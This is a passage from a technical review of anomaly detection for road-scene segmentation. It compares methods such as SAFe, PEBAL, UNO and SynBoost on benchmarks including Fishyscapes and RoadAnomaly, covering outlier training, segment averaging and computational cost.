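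The table shows how UGainS changes the AP and FPR95 of five detectors, in percent, on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. Maximized Entropy is the retrained network from Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk.

| Detector | Pixel scores | With UGainS |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.6 / 40.6 | 10.3 / 46.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 28.8 / 9.5 | 30.3 / 13.3 |
| Maximized Entropy | 41.3 / 37.7 | 48.0 / 37.9 |
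| DenseHybrid | 69.8 / 5.1 | 71.2 / 5.8 |
| RbA | 75.6 / 7.5 | 80.1 / 6.6 |

AP rises for every detector, but FPR95 gets worse for four of the five. Segments make objects that a detector already recognises stand out more. They help less with objects that have low scores throughout, and they can raise the scores of normal regions.

The pixel scores are still needed as a fallback. Using only the segment averages gave an FPR95 of 99.5%, probably because objects without a segment had no useful score.

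*OoDDINO* uses boxes instead of segments. Its detector, based on Grounding DINO, finds objects from text descriptions and also takes uncertainty maps as input. A box includes some road around the object, so the pixel scores still have to determine the outline.

The pixel scores also protect against detector mistakes. Treating everything outside the original Grounding DINO's boxes as normal raised RPL's FPR95 on RoadAnomaly from 17.7% to 28.5%. Applying separate thresholds inside and outside the boxes lowered it to 12.6%, and the full method reached 4.8%.

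*OoDDINO* does not improve every result. With RbA on RoadAnomaly21, it improved FPR95 from 11.6% to 7.7% but lowered AP from 90.9% to 85.6%.

### Averaging and background removal in SAFe

SAFe, the method by Delić and colleagues, starts with a feature-density score and uses SAM 3 to segment the whole image from a regular grid of points. Each segment n gets the mean score sₙ of its pixels. Because segments can overlap and have soft edges, a pixel's new score is a weighted average:

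S = Σₙ sₙMₙ / Σₙ Mₙ

Here Mₙ is the pixel's membership in segment n. A pixel that belongs half to a road segment with a mean score of 0.1 and half to a car segment with a mean score of 0.3 gets a score of 0.2. The pixel's original score affects the result only through the segment means, so a peak at the border disappears.

This correction may be especially important for SAFe. Its density models train only on image patches where more than 90% of the pixels have the same label, so their training data contains few of the mixed features that occur at borders. Those features could look rare at test time even though borders are common.

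Averaging can also spread an error. Suppose a shadow covers 5,000 of a road segment's 100,000 pixels. The shadow pixels score 4 and the rest score 0.1, so the mean is about 0.3. A threshold of 0.25 flags only the shadow when applied to the original scores, but flags the entire road segment when applied to the averaged scores.

The background removal described earlier is meant to correct such errors by giving the whole road the lowest score in the image. The table shows AP and FPR95 in percent after each step.

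| Detector and dataset | Pixel scores | Averaged over segments | With background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO, RoadAnomaly | 88.5 / 7.4 | 88.1 / 9.1 | 88.6 / 7.6 |
| UNO, Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 81.8 / 1.3 | 88.7 / 2.7 | 89.1 / 1.1 |
| PixOOD, RoadAnomaly | 66.4 / 27.9 | 72.3 / 25.1 | 77.8 / 14.9 |
| SAFe, RoadAnomaly | 89.7 / 7.6 | 92.7 / 7.7 | 93.7 / 5.8 |
| SAFe, Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 60.4 / 2.5 | 77.2 / 6.7 | 81.3 / 11.0 |

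Averaging alone raised FPR95 in four of the five rows. Removing the background usually corrected this, but not for SAFe on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. In that row, the full method has a much higher AP than the pixel scores alone, but more than four times the FPR95.

### Current results and costs

The best methods now leave little room for improvement on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. The table gives AP and FPR95, in percent, from Delić and colleagues.

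| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 |
| RbA | 94.5 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 0.1 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| FlowCLAS | 94.3 / 6.6 | 94.2 / 0.1 |
| SAFe | 95.9 / 4.1 | 95.5 / 0.04 |

At 95% recall on RoadObstacle21, SAFe's false positive rate implies a precision of about 88%, compared with less than 2% for MSP. The RbA figures are better than those in its original paper, so other methods' reported gains over RbA depend on which RbA results they use.

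ISSU, the dataset of Indian roads, is harder. On its still images, SAFe trained on ISSU had an AP of 58.8% and an FPR95 of 17.7%, well behind RbA's 79.1% and 3.9%. With training on Cityscapes instead, SAFe had a much lower false positive rate at 95% recall than RbA, 16.9% compared with 80.7%, despite the change of location. However, its AP fell to 32.1%, compared with 56.4% for RbA.

A method with a high AP can also raise many false alarms. On PANIC, a benchmark that labels individual unknown objects and their categories, SAFe had an AP of 94.9% but still flagged 23.4% of normal pixels at 95% recall (FPR95). The previous best FPR95 was 35.3%.

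Separating individual objects also remains difficult, which pixel-wise scores can obscure. *UGainS* shows that correctly finding only the 25 largest of the 188 objects in the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images would give a pixel-wise AP of 69.0%, but only 13.8% if every object counted equally. On OoDIS, a benchmark for segmenting individual unknown objects, SAFe had an object-level AP of 32.6% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and 41.7% on road obstacles, compared with 27.1% and 27.2% for UGainS.

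The methods have very different requirements beyond the Cityscapes training images:

| Method | Additional training data | Additional pretrained models | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-classification | Annotated real and false candidates | None | Negligible beyond the segmentation network |
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted outlier objects | None beyond the backbone | Refinement adds about 0.4% to the computation |
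| RbA | Optional pasted outlier objects | None beyond the backbone | One pass through a mask network |
| Road gaps with CLIP | None | CLIP | Not reported |
| UGainS | Optional pasted outlier objects | SAM | Not reported |
| OoDDINO | Synthetic images with anomalies | Grounding DINO | 3.5 images per second, compared with 4.6 for RPL alone |
| SAFe | None | Two DINOv3 networks and SAM 3 | 7.7 seconds per image |

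Methods without outlier training can still benefit from outside data through their pretrained models. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million image-text pairs, which almost certainly include dogs and suitcases. An object outside the segmentation network's 19 classes may therefore have appeared in the training data of the model that checks it.

SAFe is currently too slow for real-time obstacle avoidance. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 107 metres while SAFe processes one image.

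## Training the network on outliers and adding a second signal

Filters and region scores are mostly meant to lower the scores of borders. Outlier exposure instead trains the network on images or pasted objects that stand in for unknown objects, so that real unknown objects score higher. AP and FPR95 can then improve even if borders stay as uncertain as before, because both metrics depend only on how pixels rank.

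A network trained without outliers may detect only the edge of an unknown object. In *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019), such a network gave high scores to class borders, so it detected the borders of outlier patches but not the whole objects.

### Making unknown objects the most uncertain pixels

Entropy maximisation is the retraining step that Chan and colleagues combine with meta-classification. It continues the training of a finished network with a loss in two parts:

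L = (1 − λ) · (−log p_y) + λ · (−(1/19) Σₖ log pₖ)

The first part is the usual loss for a street pixel whose correct class is y. The second applies to pixels from outlier images, where no class is correct. It is lowest, at log 19 or about 2.94, when all 19 classes are equally likely. For the unknown object in the earlier four-pixel example, which the network labelled "road" with a probability of 0.95, the second part would be 5.68. Training would therefore move the object's probabilities closer to equal.

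Ordinary ambiguity between two or three classes produces entropy far below 2.94. A tie between two classes has an entropy of about 0.69, and a tie between three has 1.10. If the training worked perfectly on unknown objects, a threshold of 1.5 would separate them from nearly every border.

The outliers come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Chan and colleagues removed every image with an object that Cityscapes also covers, which left 46,751. In each of four rounds of training, they mixed 297 of these, chosen at random, with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, and they set λ to 0.9. On the *Lost and Found* test images, the AP of softmax entropy rose from 46% to 76%, and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%.

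The counts of flagged regions suggest that the improvement came from raising the scores of unknown objects. At a threshold of half the maximum entropy, retraining reduced missed objects from 662 to 415 but increased false candidates from 809 to 1,215. With the threshold raised to 0.6 of the maximum, the retrained network missed 613 objects and produced 327 false candidates, fewer of both than the original network at 0.5.

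### Void pixels compared with COCO images

Blum and colleagues had earlier tried outlier training with the void pixels of Cityscapes. They trained one network to maximise its entropy on void pixels and another to predict "void" as an additional class. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test images, the first network had an AP of 1.7%, lower than the 2.9% that softmax entropy reached without outlier training. The second had an AP of 10.3%.

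In their *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark, Chan and colleagues compared the void class with entropy maximisation on COCO. The table gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

| Dataset | Void class | Maximised entropy with COCO |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 36.8 / 63.5 | 85.5 / 15.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 9.2 / 41.5 | 85.1 / 0.8 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 11.7 / 15.3 | 44.3 / 37.7 |
| *Lost and Found*, filtered test set | 4.4 / 47.0 | 77.9 / 9.7 |

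Part of the gap between 1.7% and 85% comes from the choice of dataset, since maximised entropy reaches only 44.3% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The void class has a better FPR95 than maximised entropy on that dataset.

The networks also differ. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the network used with COCO before and after its retraining. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, retraining raised the AP of the network's entropy from 10.4% to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the training. FPR95 fell only from 40.3% to 37.7%, which suggests that the network still gave parts of some objects a confident label.

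Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk suggest that void pixels work poorly as training outliers because they are too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes. Another possible reason is that void regions are often already uncertain, as *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* notes. Maximising entropy there would mainly reinforce the high scores of ambiguous background and teach the network little about solid objects on the road.

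Void pixels can still be useful as outliers. The Dirichlet network and SynBoost, described below, also trained on them and did much better on the same test images, with SynBoost reaching an AP of 43.2%. Performance depends on what the network has to learn from the outliers as well as on which outliers are chosen.

### PEBAL

Tian and colleagues object that maximising uncertainty on outliers can also make a network less certain about the known classes. In their examples, the network retrained on COCO gives trees and bushes high anomaly scores. Their method, PEBAL, trains an extra class for abstaining and uses energy as the anomaly score.

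For a street pixel with the correct class y, the abstention loss is

−log(p_y + p_abstain / a), where a = E²

Tian and colleagues write this formula with logits instead of probabilities. Logits can be negative, which would make the logarithm undefined, so the version here uses probabilities, on the assumption that this is what they meant.

The network gets partial credit for abstaining, and the penalty a determines how much. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 and abstains with 0.9. If the pixel's energy is −12, a is 144 and the loss is 2.24. If the energy is −3, a is 9 and the loss is 1.61. The penalty for abstaining is therefore low only where the energy already suggests an anomaly. Tian and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty cannot suit both near and distant objects, or both the centre and the edge of an object.

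A second loss controls the energy directly, which the usual training loss does not. It penalises known pixels with an energy above −12 and outlier pixels with an energy below −6. The penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between the pixel's energy and the threshold.

The effect on borders follows from the formula, although Tian and colleagues do not discuss it. A border pixel with two logits of 5 and the rest at zero has an energy of −5.7, so its penalty is about 39. If both logits rise to 12, the energy falls to −12.7 and the penalty disappears, but the MSP is still about 0.5. The network can therefore give road and car equal probability and still assign the pixel the low energy of a familiar object.

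PEBAL also has a smoothness term, which penalises differences in energy between neighbouring pixels, and a sparsity term, which penalises the absolute value of the energy. The sparsity term is odd as printed, because known pixels have strongly negative energy, and shrinking its absolute value makes them look more anomalous. The term's weight is only 0.000003, so this probably has little effect.

Tian and colleagues tested the parts on the *Lost and Found* test images, with pasted COCO objects as outliers in every version.

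| Training | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional class with entropy maximisation | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Energy loss only | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Abstention with the energy-based penalty, plus energy loss | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus smoothness and sparsity | 78.3% | 0.8% |

Abstention reduces false positives the most, and the energy loss helps only when combined with it. The last two terms remove about a third of the remaining false positives. However, evaluation on this dataset covers only the road and the objects on it, so it doesn't test borders between buildings, trees and sky.

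Evaluation on Fishyscapes Lost and Found covers the whole scene. On its validation images, PEBAL had an FPR95 of 4.8%, compared with 41.8% for the energy score of the same network before PEBAL training. That is about 630,000 fewer false positives in a Cityscapes-sized image, too many for most of them to have been at object borders.

PEBAL did much worse on more varied roads. Its FPR95 was 44.6% on RoadAnomaly, and its AP on RoadObstacle21 was 5.0%, compared with 85.1% for maximised entropy. This may be because PEBAL trains only the last block of the network, so it cannot change how earlier layers represent snow or gravel, but no published test isolates this effect.

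### Checking the labels against the image

An early alternative separated anomaly detection from class prediction. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection* (2018) trains a second model only to distinguish the street images from those in ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. Because this model does not distinguish "road" from "car", ambiguity between the two should not affect its score.

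SynBoost, the method in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, still uses pixel-wise uncertainty but adds an image comparison. A generator creates a new street image from the predicted labels, and a trained network detects differences between that image and the photograph.

The comparison can help where uncertainty fails. If the segmentation network confidently labels a box "road", the generated image shows asphalt where the original shows the box. At an ordinary border, the labels may be uncertain but still describe the scene correctly, so the two images should look similar. When a dog gets a patchwork of labels, the generator produces a blur that is hard to compare with the original, but the uncertainty is high.

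The comparison network receives both images, the predicted labels and three further maps:

- the softmax entropy;
- the softmax distance, 1 − p₁ + p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities, so that a tie gives 1;
- the perceptual difference, which measures how far the features of the two images differ in a network trained on ImageNet.

The researchers trained the network on two kinds of anomalies: void regions, and known objects whose labels they swapped before generating the image. The final score is a weighted average of the network's output and the three maps.

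In an ablation on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the full method had a mean AP of 55% and a mean FPR95 of 40% over five training runs. Without the final averaging step, AP was 58% but FPR95 was 66%. A version without the uncertainty maps had an AP of 39% and an FPR95 of 64%. The maps evidently flag some objects that the comparison misses, even though they are a weaker detector on their own.

The generator makes SynBoost slow. In a comparison by Tian and colleagues, it took 1.95 seconds per image and PEBAL took 0.55.

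### Adding an outlier class to uncertainty

Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, argue that methods like entropy maximisation mix up two different things, uncertainty about the known classes and resemblance to an outlier. Their score, UNO, measures each one and adds them:

UNO = p_outlier − maxₖ pₖ

p_outlier is the probability of an extra class trained on outliers, and the maximum covers only the known classes. The table uses invented probabilities to show why the sum can work better than either part.

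| Pixel | Highest known class | Outlier class | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road interior | 0.99 | 0.00 | −0.99 |
| Border between road and car | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| Unusual bicycle | 0.80 | 0.18 | −0.62 |
| Unknown object similar to a training outlier | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Unknown object unlike any training outlier | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

Uncertainty alone ranks the border as more anomalous than the first unknown object, and the outlier class alone ranks the bicycle as more anomalous than the second unknown object. Adding the two scores ranks both unknown objects above everything familiar. The combined score would still miss an object that the network confidently labels "road" and that resembles none of the outliers it was trained on.

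UNO runs on Mask2Former, so it scores each mask and then computes each pixel's score from the mask scores. Mask2Former already has a "no object" class for unused masks. Delić and colleagues add a separate outlier class because unused masks occur in every ordinary image.

At 95% recall in one of their examples from Fishyscapes Lost and Found, uncertainty flags the borders of known classes and the outlier class flags some known objects, but adding the two scores removes most of these false alarms, as intended. The next table gives AP and FPR95 in percent on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found and on RoadAnomaly, with pasted objects from the ADE20K image collection as outliers.

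| Score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 74.1 / 4.5 | 66.2 / 8.0 |
| Outlier class only | 69.0 / 1.6 | 80.4 / 19.8 |
| UNO | 81.8 / 1.3 | 88.5 / 7.4 |

On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, adding the outlier class to uncertainty lowers FPR95 by 3.2 points, or about 54,000 pixels in a Cityscapes-sized image. Border pixels could account for most of an improvement that small, although Delić and colleagues did not count them.

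### Objections to training on outliers

PEBAL and UNO both paste objects into street images for training, so a network could learn to detect the pasting. Their results on Fishyscapes Static, whose test objects are also pasted, are consistent with this. PEBAL's FPR95 is 1.7% on Static and 7.6% on the real photographs of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and UNO's is 0.3% on Static and 2.7% on Lost and Found. But energy without any outlier training shows a similar gap on the validation images, with 17.8% on Static and 41.8% on Lost and Found. The real objects are often very small, and the SynBoost paper suggests that pasted objects are easier for uncertainty methods in general.

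Entropy maximisation provides better evidence, because it uses whole COCO images with no pasted edges and still works on real photographs. Pasting also gave no clear advantage in the tests by Tian and colleagues on *Lost and Found*. Their entropy baseline with pasted objects had an AP of 69.0% and an FPR95 of 8.0%, while the network trained on whole images had 71.2% and 6.0%. The baseline had an extra class, so the comparison isn't exact. Detecting pasted edges may inflate results on Fishyscapes Static, but it cannot explain why outlier training works on real roads.

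Another way to avoid cut edges is to generate the whole scene. In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) insert the shapes of bears, deer, cows and rocks into Cityscapes label maps and have a generator turn each map into an image. They use the generator only to produce training data, so unlike SynBoost's generator, it does not slow down detection.

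Training outliers may also resemble the test objects. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk acknowledge that COCO's cats share visual features with the dogs in their test data. However, results from Tian and colleagues suggest that such resemblance isn't essential. They trained PEBAL with outliers from a single randomly chosen COCO class. Across six random seeds, it averaged an AP of 53.6% and an FPR95 of 7.0% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, compared with 57.9% and 5.1% with three quarters of the classes. Some of the single classes, such as dining tables and clocks, rarely appear on roads.

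This also counts against the idea that void pixels fail only because they lack variety, but the test covers one method and a dataset with few kinds of obstacle. When classifying whole images instead of pixels, UNO detected clearly unfamiliar images better with generated outliers than with real ones (AUROC 92.5% versus 89.6%). Training on real outliers can therefore bias a detector towards similar ones.

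The third concern is accuracy on the known classes, which Nayal and colleagues say outlier training harms. The size of the loss varies a lot:

| Method | mIoU before | mIoU after |
|---|---|---|
| Void class | 80.3% | 70.4% |
| Maximised entropy, DeepLabv3+ | 90% | 89% |
| Maximised entropy, DualGCN | 80% | 76% |
| UNO | 83.5% | 83.7% |

PEBAL loses between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and SynBoost loses nothing because it leaves the segmentation network unchanged. The outliers are probably not the only cause of the void network's large loss, because Bayesian DeepLab, which Blum and colleagues retrained without outliers, also reached only 73.8%.

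A small loss in segmentation accuracy from retraining can be offset when flagged pixels count as lost from their class. When Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk flagged all pixels with entropy above 0.2 of the maximum, the original network lost 5 points of mIoU and the retrained one lost 3.

### Training without real outliers

Delić and colleagues also trained UNO on generated outliers. A normalizing flow learns to produce patches that resemble the training data but that the classifier can't clearly assign to any one known class. These aims conflict, so the patches should fall near the boundary of the training distribution. The flow is then frozen, and the classifier learns to assign the flow's patches to the outlier class. Training both at once would fail, because the flow could meet the classifier's objective by producing patches that all look alike.

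The outlier class was much worse at detecting unknown objects when the network trained on these patches instead of real objects. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, its AP was 26.6%, compared with 69.0% after training on real objects, and its FPR95 was 91.1%. Uncertainty from the patch-trained network still had an AP of 71.9%, and adding the outlier class raised this to 74.5%.

The table compares the two versions of UNO on hidden test images, with AP and FPR95 in percent.

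| Dataset | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 96.1 / 2.3 | 96.3 / 2.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 89.0 / 0.6 | 93.2 / 0.2 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 56.4 / 55.1 | 74.8 / 2.7 |

Training on generated outliers works almost as well as training on real ones on RoadAnomaly21, where objects are large. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the version trained on generated outliers flags more than half of the normal pixels at 95% recall, compared with only 6.9% on the validation images. The test images therefore probably include some unknown objects that it assigns to a known class with high confidence.

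Generated or pasted outliers are imperfect, and rare known classes can look as unfamiliar as unknown objects. The 2025 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* addresses both problems by predicting a distribution over probabilities instead of a single value, so that the score reflects how little evidence the network has. It reports that this makes outlier exposure more effective. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies synthetic outliers to the related task of detecting whole objects.

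SAFe, also from 2026, trains without outliers and comes close to both versions of UNO on RoadAnomaly21, though it uses large pretrained models.
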